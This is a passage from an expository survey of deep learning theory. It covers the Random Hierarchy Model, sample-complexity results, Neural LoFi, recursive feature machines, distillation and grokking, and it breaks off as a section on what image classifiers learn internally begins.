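Training cannot always find such compact solutions. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function efficiently only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a result of this kind implies Telgarsky's function is hard to learn by gradient methods. So depth can help with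 learning only on tasks that a shallow network can do slightly better than chance and a deep network can do well. Tasks built from a hierarchy of parts can have this property.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed an artificial task of this sort, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates strings of symbols, and the network has to recover the class that each string came from. The generator works from the top down:

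1. It picks one of n_c classes at random.
2. It replaces the class with a group of s high-level features. Each class has m interchangeable groups, and the generator picks one at random.
3. It replaces each high-level feature with a group of s lower-level features, again picking one of m interchangeable groups.
4. It continues until it has made L rounds of replacements. The resulting string of d = sᴸ symbols is the input.

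Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the replacement rules at random when they create a task, then keep them fixed. They call groups synonyms if they stand for the same feature. No group can stand for two different features, so every input has exactly one correct class.

Here is a small task with two classes, two rounds of replacement, and two synonyms for everything:

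| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| Class A | PQ or QR |
| Class B | PR or RP |
| P | xx or yz |
| Q | xy or zx |
| R | zz or yx |

The inputs are 16 four-letter strings. The strings xxxy and yzzx both belong to class A, since both come from PQ, yet they share no letter in any position. The strings zxzz and xxzz differ only in their first letter, but zxzz belongs to A and xxzz to B. A classifier that compares whole strings letter by letter has the same trouble as one that compares photographs of Samoyeds and wolves pixel by pixel.

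A learner that knew the synonyms could replace each pair of letters with a single symbol, then replace the pair of symbols with a class. Nobody tells the network about P, Q and R, but it can work out which pairs are synonyms from how often they occur in each class:

| First two letters | Hidden symbol | Share of such inputs in class A |
|---|---|---|
| xx or yz | P | 1/2 |
| xy or zx | Q | 1 |
| zz or yx | R | 0 |

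Synonyms always have the same share, because the class depends only on the hidden symbol. The shares also provide the weak shallow signal that Malach and colleagues' theorem requires. A classifier that used only the first two letters would be right 75% of the time.

### How many examples the task takes

In a finite training set the shares are only estimates, and a network needs enough examples to tell real differences from chance ones. Cagnetta and colleagues used this to predict the sample complexity. Take a task with n_c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. There are mv = 64 possible pairs of bottom-level symbols, and their estimate is that a pair's true frequency in a class typically deviates from the average by about 1/√8, or 35%. With P training examples, a given pair appears in a given position in a given class about P/512 times. Chance variation in a count of N is about 1/√N of its size,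 so it falls to 35% when N is 8, which means P = 4,096. The same calculation in symbols gives

P ≈ n_c × mᴸ

They tested this formula by training convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the task, counting a version as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of training examples needed closely followed n_c mᴸ and did not depend on the vocabulary size. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Since the input length is d = sᴸ, the formula grows as a power of d, which is d³ in this example.

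Two-layer networks did far worse. They learned only when the training set contained a substantial fixed share of all possible inputs, of which there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)). For a task with eight of everything and s = 2, the numbers are:

| Levels L | Input length d | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 281 trillion |

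Cagnetta and colleagues measured the two-layer networks only at L = 2, and they used a looser standard, which required the error to fall below 70% of the error from guessing. Comparing 4,096 with some share of 16,777,216 is therefore an extrapolation, although the looser standard favours the two-layer networks.

Deep networks trained in the lazy regime, where features hardly change, also needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the task. The learned-parts account predicts that they would need more examples than deep networks that learn features. The two-layer networks could learn features but still failed, so this task requires both depth and feature learning.

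Deep networks lose their advantage when no part of the input helps predict the class on its own. Cagnetta and colleagues made a version of the task in which each group of symbols is equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is the parity problem. Bengio and LeCun used parity to show how compact a deep solution can be, but gradient-based training cannot learn parity efficiently.

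### What happens to synonyms inside the network

Cagnetta and colleagues also checked whether the trained networks had found the hidden symbols. They replaced all of an input's groups at one level with random synonyms and measured how much a given layer's activity changed. They then divided the average squared change by the average squared difference between the layer's responses to two unrelated inputs. This ratio, which they call synonymic sensitivity, is 0 if the layer responds identically to synonyms and about 1 if swapping synonyms changes the layer as much as swapping the whole input would.

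The second layer's sensitivity fell at the training-set size where the network learned the task. Rescaling the training-set sizes by n_c mᴸ made the curves for tasks with different numbers of levels and symbols coincide. In the three-level task with eight of everything, layers from the second onwards stopped distinguishing the lowest-level synonyms, and layers from the third onwards stopped distinguishing those one level up.

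Swapping synonyms never changes the class, so the output of any network that gets every label right must be unaffected by such swaps. A network that only fitted a decision surface could meet that requirement at the last step, but these networks met it early and in the order of the hierarchy. The second layer is the earliest place this could happen, since a single linear transformation of the input cannot in general treat synonyms alike. The hidden symbols therefore pass two of the four tests for an intermediate concept, because training produced them and they track a recurring property of the data. There is also good evidence that later layers compose them into larger units. However, the measurement changes the input rather than the features, so it doesn't directly test whether altering a hidden symbol inside the network would change the answer.

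### A proof for the deep network

The formula n_c mᴸ was at first supported only by experiments and an approximate argument. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network trained only on inputs and class labels can learn the task from about mᴸ examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

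The proof uses a simplified kind of training that finishes each layer before starting the next, beginning with the layer nearest the input. Each layer is trained to predict the final class from a single group of symbols, the first one at its level. That is too little information to get the class right, so its best output is the probability of each class given that group. In the small task above, the first layer would learn to output (½, ½) for xx and yz, (1, 0) for xy and zx, and (0, 1) for zz and yx. These three distinct outputs can stand in for the letters P, Q and R, and the next layer uses them as its symbols. Because the network is convolutional, it applies what it learned from the first group to every other position.

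Each layer applies a fixed set of random non-linear features that approximate a Gaussian kernel, and then one learned weighting. A single layer is a shallow classifier. The intermediate concepts come from stacking these layers, because each one receives inputs in which synonyms already look nearly the same.

Ren and colleagues assume that the designer knows the group size s and arranges the network to match, and that groups with different meanings have noticeably different class probabilities. They show that random rules satisfy the second assumption with high probability in one range of settings. They did not prove that every shallow network needs exponentially more examples than a deep one, which remains a conjecture.

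### Hierarchies of continuous quantities

The Random Hierarchy Model uses discrete symbols, but a similar advantage appears when the hidden features are continuous. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) studied targets in which many inputs determine a smaller number of hidden quantities, which then determine a single number. In their main example, the input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve. The target first computes about √d weighted sums z₁, z₂, … of these numbers (about 32 sums when d = 1,000). It then applies the same cubic polynomial to each z, adds the results with random weights to get one number h, and returns tanh(h), where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1.

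The network has to learn this target from pairs of inputs and outputs, without seeing the z's or h. Dandi and colleagues estimated how many pairs different methods need as d grows. Their formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures for d = 1,000 are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Method | What it learns | Examples | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | the quadratic part of the target | d² | 1,000,000 |
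| Fixed kernel | the cubic part | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Two-layer network | the z's and a cubic approximation | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Two-layer network | the next term of the approximation | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Three-layer network | the z's (first stage) | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Three-layer network | h, and with it the whole target | d^1.5 | 32,000 |

A fixed kernel has to treat all 1,000 inputs alike because it cannot adapt to the 32 combinations of inputs that determine the target. The inputs form about half a million pairs, any of which could matter to the quadratic part. A network that learns features can find the 32 combinations, which have 32 × 1,000 weights in total, hence the figure of 32,000. The remaining problem then has 32 inputs instead of 1,000.

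The two-layer network gets this far but then has to fit tanh(h) as a polynomial in the z's. The next useful term has degree six, and 32⁶ is about a billion. The three-layer network uses its second layer to compute h itself, so its last layer only has to fit a curve in one variable, which takes very few examples.

In this task, h is an intermediate concept in a strong sense because nobody gives the network its value, training produces a layer that computes it, and the output depends on the input only through h. A kernel machine could also approximate the target, but it would need too many resources to be practical.

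The theorem covers three-layer networks under restrictive conditions. Training proceeds one layer at a time, with fresh data for each, and the update to the second layer includes a correction that ordinary gradient descent lacks. Dandi and colleagues also ran simulations with ordinary gradient descent. Three-layer networks started to learn at about d^1.5 examples and reached a lower error than the best possible two-layer network could with that many examples. They saw the same mechanism when all three layers trained together, but have no proof for that case. They note that the theorem does not apply to some targets, including one that returns only the sign of the product of three hidden quantities. This target is a continuous relative of parity, and again no single quantity carries information about the answer.

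### Labels that expose a hierarchy

In all these tasks, the final label has to carry some information about each hidden feature. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies data in which the hidden features are labelled as well. Every example comes with many yes-or-no labels, which for a photograph might include "dark region", "curved line", "wheel" and "car". Some labels are simple functions of the input, and every other label is a simple function of labels below it. A function is simple here if the sign of a polynomial of limited degree gives its value. The learner does not know which labels are simple functions of the input or how the labels depend on one another.

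Daniely proved that layer-by-layer training can learn all the labels, with a number of examples and a network size that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and labels. The proof uses a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer below. The first layer gets the simplest labels right, though possibly by small margins, such as 0.5 for a label whose true value is 1. Such a margin may be too unreliable for learning the next level of labels, so the following layers enlarge it. For example, a layer can change a value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³, and repeating this takes 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Once the values are close enough to 1 or −1, the network can compute the next level of labels from them and repeat the process.

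The hierarchy can have very many levels. Earlier theorems about gradient descent covered functions that a circuit can compute in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input size. Daniely's result covers functions that need polynomially many steps. For any circuit of reasonable size, one can construct a hierarchy that a network can learn and that includes the circuit's output among its labels.

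Daniely explains where so many helpful labels could come from with what the paper calls a "brain dump". Suppose a person's brain is a circuit with several levels of neurons, each of which is on or off depending on a few neurons in the level below. The person can recognise a car but can't describe the circuit. A learner given only the answers "car" and "not car" might face an impossible task, since such a circuit could even compute a cryptographic function. But the person can also point out wheels, windows, dark areas and anything else that seems relevant. Daniely models each of these extra labels as a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons at one level. If there are enough labels at every level, then with high probability they form a hierarchy that the theorem covers. This is because the votes at one level together hold enough information about its neurons to make each label at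 the next level a simple function of those votes.

Daniely suggests that modern systems succeed partly because people have filled the internet with descriptions, from very simple to very complex, that may act as labels for many of the steps in human thinking.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the previous results that networks discover concepts for themselves. A network whose training data includes the label "wheel" is trained directly to detect wheels, whereas a network trained only on the label "car" would have to learn to detect them without that label. The brain-dump argument also needs more labels at each level than the circuit has neurons there, and every training example must include all of them. Daniely acknowledges that a real training image usually has only one of its correct labels, for example "dog" without "animal". The theorem does establish that the network computes complex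 labels from simpler ones it has already learned, because it has no efficient way to learn the complex labels directly from the input.

### Neural LoFi: a new kernel at every layer

The most direct connection between learned features and kernel machines comes from Neural Low-Degree Filtering, or Neural LoFi, which Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. It is a simplified model of what gradient descent does early in training, when the weights start out very small. In that situation each layer learns almost independently of the others, and the weights grow fastest along certain directions. Neural LoFi calculates these directions explicitly instead of waiting for training to find them. For a task with labels y = 1 and y = −1, it builds each layer as follows:

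1. It starts from the features of the layer below, or from the raw input in the case of the first layer.
2. It gives every weighted sum φ of these features a score, the average of y × φ² over the training examples. The weights in each sum have a fixed total size, so a feature can't get a high score just by having large weights.
3. It keeps the few sums with the largest positive or negative scores, along with the one that has the strongest direct correlation with y.
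4. It passes these through a large number of random non-linear units, which gives the next layer a rich set of features to search.

After the last layer, it fits an ordinary linear classifier.

XOR shows what the score measures. Write the two inputs as 1 and −1, and let y be 1 when they differ and −1 when they match:

| x₁ | x₂ | y | y × x₁² | y × (x₁ + x₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
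| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| | | Average | 0 | −2 |

The input x₁ alone scores zero, while the sum x₁ + x₂ scores −2, or −1 after its weights are scaled to the standard size. The OR unit and the AND unit both compare this sum with a threshold. If the two inputs were pixels in an image of 400 random pixels, all the other pixels would score close to zero, and Neural LoFi would discard them. But if the label were the parity of three pixels, every weighted sum would score zero, so the first layer would have nothing to select.

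With finitely many examples, even useless features get scores slightly different from zero. A useful feature becomes learnable once its true score exceeds this noise, which shrinks as the training set grows. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues tested this on an artificial hierarchy in which the features at each level are quadratic functions of those below. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while Neural LoFi needs about d^2.5. For d = 100, that is 100 million examples compared with 100,000.

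Each layer's features define a kernel, so all of this can be restated in terms of kernels. Neural LoFi looks for features that are simple as measured by the current kernel and that help predict the label, then uses them to build the next layer's kernel. This produces a sequence of kernels K₀, K₁, K₂, …, and the final classifier is linear in the features of the last one.

In this model, each account correctly describes part of the same network. The last step fits a flat boundary in a fixed space, as a support vector machine does, which matches the decision-surface account. But the labels determined that space and its kernel through features that each layer selected and the next layer built on, which matches the learned-parts account. Unlike Domingos's theorem, Neural LoFi also predicts which features each layer will select and roughly how many examples each feature requires, so researchers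 can test the theory on real networks. By contrast, methods that repeatedly reweight a kernel identify the important features only after fitting a predictor.

### From artificial hierarchies to real data

Almost all of these results concern data that researchers built to have a hierarchy. The results show that gradient-based training can find and exploit a hierarchy, but whether photographs and text have the right kind is an empirical question. Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough estimate for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels, and between 5 and 15 synonyms for each feature, their formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them from images. With 30 synonyms, the same formula gives 270,000 examples, more than five times the size of the CIFAR-10 training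 set. The agreement therefore shows only that a hierarchy of this kind is compatible with how networks perform on CIFAR-10.

Real images also differ from the Random Hierarchy Model, in which every feature occupies a fixed block of positions, no group of symbols is ambiguous, and all synonyms are equally common. In a photograph, a wheel can appear almost anywhere, be half hidden behind a kerb, or be so blurred that it looks the same as a plate.

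The other major simplification is training one layer at a time. Engineers normally train all the layers together, so that later layers can influence what earlier ones learn. Ren and colleagues mention an example, due to Allen-Zhu and Li, in which layer-by-layer training fails because errors in the early layers need correction from the later ones. This suggests that ordinary training can learn more than the theorems show. However, some evidence suggests that the simplification does not matter much for the Random Hierarchy Model itself. Cagnetta and colleagues trained all the layers together in their experiments and found the same dependence on mᴸ that Ren and colleagues later proved for layers trained separately. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), CLAPP, a method that sends no error signals back through the network, needs a comparable number of examples.

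Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues went furthest in testing their theory on real images, using CIFAR-10 with the labels reduced to "animal" and "vehicle". Neural LoFi had a lower error rate than a linear model or a network with fixed random features, and it matched or beat ordinary training when data was scarce or training had just begun. As they increased the number of images, individual features settled into their final form at close to the predicted training-set sizes. When they trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer's features moved in distinct steps towards those Neural LoFi had selected. The distinct steps disappeared when they trained all the layers together.

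They also applied the method to a convolutional design. In the first layer, it selected a colour filter and then filters for local contrast and edges, much like those in the first layer of an ordinary trained network. No one had labelled any edges, so these features came only from their statistical relationship with the labels "animal" and "vehicle". Features in deeper layers responded only to more structured spatial patterns. These patterns are consistent with parts of objects, but no feature was identified as detecting a specific part, such as a wheel or window.

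## Experiments with shallow methods that copy deep networks or learn features

A shallow method may do worse than a deep network because it cannot express the right function, or because it cannot find that function from the training data. To separate these possibilities, some researchers trained a network with one hidden layer to copy a deep network's outputs, and others gave kernel machines a way to learn features. Both changes removed much of the difference in performance on some tasks. The kernel experiments also show that feature learning does not require a neural network, although the features these machines learned are much simpler than a wheel detector.

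### Shallow students of deep teachers

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow "student" networks to imitate deep "teachers". They trained the teacher in the ordinary way, ran inputs through it, and recorded the score it gave to every possible label. The student then learned to reproduce those scores without using the true labels. The scores contain more information than the labels. For example, a label might only identify a picture as a dog, while the scores also show that the teacher scored "cat" higher than "truck".

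They tested this on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings used for the task of recognising individual speech sounds. The teacher was a group of nine deep convolutional networks whose combined predictions had an error rate of 18.5%.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 12 million | true labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | true labels | 23.6% |
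| Three hidden layers | 12 million | true labels | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three hidden layers | 13 million | true labels | 19.5% |
| One hidden layer | 12 million | teacher's scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | teacher's scores | 20.0% |

The small student did slightly better than the network with three hidden layers, which had about as many parameters. One hidden layer was therefore enough to represent a function that good, but training a shallow network on the labels did not produce one, even with 15 times as many parameters. Ba and Caruana concluded that deep learning may work well partly because deep architectures suit current training methods.

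Their results on CIFAR-10 were less convincing. The student needed a convolutional layer, a million extra images, and about 30 times as many parameters as a single teacher, and it still made more mistakes. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with a better teacher, a group of 16 networks with 93.8% accuracy. They searched automatically for each student's best settings so that poor tuning would not explain a failure.

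| Student's design | Accuracy with 1 million parameters | Accuracy with 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Convolution made the largest difference, as it did for fixed kernels. Extra layers without convolution added at most about four points. Depth clearly helped convolutional students, and the smallest with two convolutional layers beat the largest with one. The success on TIMIT therefore does not carry over to photographs, at least for students of this size.

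Even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would reveal little about how the teacher works, because the two could reach the same answers in different ways, like the XOR classifiers. A student with one hidden layer also learns what its hidden units respond to, unlike a shallow classifier with fixed features. The TIMIT result weakens the argument that a deep network must contain a hierarchy of learned parts because no shallow network of reasonable size could compute the same function. But in these experiments, a deep network had to find the function before a shallow one could copy it.

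### The recursive feature machine

An ordinary kernel machine cannot change its measure of similarity during training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, added this ability and called the result a recursive feature machine, or RFM. An RFM has a table of numbers M, with one row and one column for each number in the input. It measures the squared distance between inputs x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), so M determines how much each difference counts. The algorithm has five steps:

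1. Set M to the identity matrix, which has 1 in every diagonal place and 0 elsewhere. This gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel machine f to the training examples, using this distance in the kernel.
3. At each training example, calculate the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast f changes as each input number changes. Multiply every pair of its entries to form a table, the outer product ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.
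4. Average these tables over the training examples and use the average as the new M.
5. Go back to step 2.

Unlike the tangent kernel, an RFM uses gradients with respect to the input, and it has no layers.

Suppose that the target is f(x) = x₁x₂ and that each example has 100 independent input numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, ..., 0), so the top left corner of its outer product is

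| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | x₂² | x₁x₂ | 0 |
| **x₂** | x₁x₂ | x₁² | 0 |
| **x₃** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squares average 1 and the product x₁x₂ averages 0, so M has 1 in the first two diagonal places and 0 everywhere else. The original squared distance between two random examples averages 200, and x₁ and x₂ contribute only 4 of that. The new distance depends only on x₁ and x₂, so the next kernel machine has a problem with two inputs instead of 100.

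M can also represent combinations of inputs. If the target is x₁ + x₂, all four entries in the corner equal 1, and the squared distance becomes the squared difference between two examples' values of x₁ + x₂. The RFM has learned the same sum that the OR and AND units in the XOR network threshold.

These calculations use the gradients of the true function, but an RFM has only the gradients of its current estimate. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that, in the setting it analyses, the gradients of the first fit already identify the directions the target depends on, even though that fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear version of the RFM, the error in M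 shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the dimension and n the number of examples.

### How closely RFMs match networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that networks learn features in this way. For a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each input and to pairs of inputs. They suggested that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input, and proved this under restrictive conditions. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tasks, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85.

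Both of those quantities come from the same network, so agreement between them may not show how the features arose. Comparing a network with an RFM is more informative because the two share no weights. On 12 tasks of labelling photographs of faces, the main direction in the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the network's first layer.

The matrices can also reveal unexpected features. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its matrix gave most weight to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points.

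On the same 121 tasks, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy and neural networks 79.4%. The RFMs took 40 minutes in total, and the networks took five hours. But the same kernel without feature learning scored 83.8%, so learned features account for only 1.6 points of the six-point lead. The data were tables with an average of about 29 columns. Each column in a table usually measures something meaningful already, so a hierarchy of features has less to add than it does with photographs.

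An RFM's features do fairly well on the four tests for an intermediate concept. Training produces them, they affect the output, and the RFM can use a single matrix for several answers. They can also track real properties of the data, as the eye pixels apparently did. However, each feature is only a weighted sum of input numbers, and the RFM never builds one learned feature from another. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it learns only the kind of feature found in a network's first layer.

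### Learning a hierarchy by reweighting inputs

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* that hierarchical learning is "not unique" to neural networks either. Their method is a simpler relative of the RFM that keeps one weight for each input variable. It fits a kernel machine, sets each weight to the average squared derivative of the fit with respect to that variable, rescales the weights, and repeats with fresh examples.

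One of their tests used 500 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and the target

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

With roughly as many examples as inputs, an ordinary kernel machine detects only x₁ and x₂. It is unlikely to find x₁x₂x₃, because 500 inputs form about 20.7 million triples. But once x₁ and x₂ have large weights, the kernel is most sensitive to combinations that include them, and only 498 triples contain both. The method can then detect x₃, and after that x₄. It adds a small constant to every weight so that x₃, which appears useless in the first round, is not eliminated before the method can detect it. In the experiment, about 270 examples per round were enough to identify all four inputs, and the method predicted better than the networks that Zhu and colleagues trained for comparison.

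The number of examples the method needs depends on the target's "leap", the largest number of new inputs that a learner has to discover at once. The target above has a leap of 1, because a learner that takes its terms in order meets at most one new input in each. The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap of 3. For d inputs, the reweighted kernel needs slightly more than d^(leap − ½) examples. An earlier theorem for two-layer networks gives about d training steps for a leap of 1 and d^(leap − 1) for larger leaps. If each step uses one new example, the kernel needs fewer examples than the network at a leap of 1 but more at larger leaps. With 500 inputs and a leap of 3, the formulas give about 5.6 million examples for the kernel and 250,000 for the network. These figures omit constants, and Zhu and colleagues found the kernel at least comparable to networks in all their experiments.

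Zhu and colleagues introduce hierarchical learning with the example of an aeroplane recognised by its doors, wheels and wings, but their method only finds relevant inputs in a helpful order. It does not build features out of other features. The method reweights inputs, which is a linear transformation, as is multiplying them by an RFM's matrix. A single linear transformation cannot in general treat the synonyms of the Random Hierarchy Model alike, so the method would have trouble with them.

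### Modular arithmetic without a network

Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock. With 61 hours on the dial, 40 + 30 is 9. A network trained on some of the possible sums often memorises them quickly but fails on the rest, then much later jumps to near-perfect accuracy on those too. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced the same effect with RFMs. They represented each number as a list of 61 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so nothing in the input indicated that 40 comes just before 41. The kernel machine fitted every training example exactly from the first round. Its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds, with no improvement in test error, and then rose sharply to 100%.

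The matrix M had been changing steadily throughout. The part that links the first number to the second gradually developed stripes, until each row was a copy of the row above shifted by one place. The machine had learned a feature that treats the positions as a circle. For multiplication, the stripes became visible only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2, which turns multiplication into addition. Someone who did not know to reorder them would have missed a feature that was already there.

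To test whether the stripes mattered, they multiplied the inputs by a random matrix with this striped structure and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the result. It learned the task and outperformed the RFMs that had to learn the structure. The same change helped networks with one hidden layer. Networks trained on 17.5% of the possible sums reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data with the change, but had not reached it after 3,000 passes without it. Networks trained on the original inputs also developed striped matrices.

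Mallinar and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the stripes work. They proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices, trained on every possible pair, performs the calculation that earlier researchers had attributed to networks. This calculation represents each number as rotations around a circle and adds numbers by combining their rotations. But the theorem applies when each possible answer has its own matrix, whereas in practice an RFM uses one matrix for all answers and is trained on only some of the pairs.

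In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) made the RFM learn the wrong structure by training it on every sum modulo 61 except the doubles, such as 7 + 7. It got every double wrong. When they removed one more training example at random, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98%.

The non-doubles all come in mirror pairs, such as 7 + 9 and 9 + 7. The matrix showed that the RFM had learned only that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which doesn't help with 7 + 7 because it is its own mirror image. Removing a single example broke the symmetry, but removing both members of a mirror pair did not help, however many pairs Tomàs and colleagues removed. They then started an RFM with the matrix that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the sums. It answered a new sum correctly exactly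 when the training set contained its mirror image. A learned feature can therefore correspond to a real property of the data and determine the model's answers, yet still be the wrong one for the task. Tomàs and colleagues point out that symmetry completely determines the answers in modular arithmetic, but not in most data, including images of handwritten digits.

RFMs also do worse than networks on some versions of these problems. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that they fell behind when some training labels were wrong, when some kinds of example were more common than others, or when the numbers were encoded in a more complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, so the RFMs' difficulties came partly from how they fitted the labels, not only from the kind of features they could represent.

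### The order in which networks learn

A network can also behave like a shallow classifier at one point in training and not at another. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with linear classifiers throughout training. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

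Here F is the network's answer, L is the linear classifier's answer and Y is the true label. I(F; Y) is the information that the network's answers give about the labels, and I(F; Y | L) is the information they add beyond the linear classifier's answers. If they add nothing, μ equals I(F; Y), and the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

In one test the network had to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. By the time it had become as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of its success. An equally accurate classifier with random mistakes would have explained 31%. After that the network kept improving, but μ stayed about the same, so the network had retained what it had in common with the linear classifier and learned something else as well. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar but less clear progression when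 they compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers.

Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the early network's decision surface may be very complicated away from the data, even when a linear classifier gives nearly the same answers on real images.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed the related idea that networks first use simple statistics of the data, starting with the average value of each pixel and then how pairs of pixels vary together. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing images from one class so that these two statistics matched those of another class. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics they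 matched, compared with 10% by chance. By the end of training, the figure had often fallen below 10%.

They also generated random images that matched a class only in these statistics. The images generated for CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, but networks could classify many of them early in training and lost much of this ability later. Similarly, language models first did well on random text that matched only the frequencies of individual word fragments, then on text that also matched the frequencies of adjacent pairs. They later got worse at both. The larger models then improved again, apparently because they had learned to pick up such patterns from the text they were given.

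*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order of learning in models that generate images. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks simply learn the most frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to have simple statistics.

This order is compatible with both accounts of deep learning. A boundary could start out almost flat and bend as training continues, or a network could learn simple features and then build others from them. The order is also not unique to networks, because a fixed kernel also learns the simplest parts of a target from the fewest examples. The experiments show that a network can look more like a shallow classifier early in training than later. By the end of training, the networks in Belrose and colleagues' experiments relied on patterns that averages and pairwise correlations do not capture,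 but the tests do not show whether those patterns were parts of objects.

### Learned features do not require a network

People often contrast deep networks, which learn features, with kernel machines, which do not. These experiments and the theorems about lazy training show that the type of model and the origin of its features are separate matters:

| | Features fixed before training | Features learned in training |
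|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine | Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | Recursive feature machine |
| Neural network | Very wide network in the lazy regime | Ordinary trained network |

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes feature learning as "natively absent" in kernel machines and attributes the RFM's feature learning to its changing matrix. So a kernel machine's success on a task does not show that the task can be solved without learned features.

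The experiments provide much less evidence about large models. An RFM learns one linear transformation of its input, and its matrix has an entry for every pair of input values, or about 764 million entries for a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels. The networks that matched RFMs on modular arithmetic had a single hidden layer, and the comparison on faces covered only the first layer. A large language model has dozens of layers that work on the outputs of earlier ones, and it may need to process the same word differently in different sentences. Reproducing a small network's first layer with a kernel machine does not show what those later layers have learned.

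## What has been found inside image classifiers

The most direct way to check whether a network has learned intermediate concepts is to look for them inside it. Researchers have done this mostly with convolutional image classifiers, because they can compare what a unit responds to with what people see in the same picture. They have found good evidence of learned part detectors, such as those for windows, car bodies and wheels that combine into a car detector. They have also found units that respond to several unrelated things, and a network that produces a perfect picture despite disorganized internal representations.

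### Edges, textures, parts and objects

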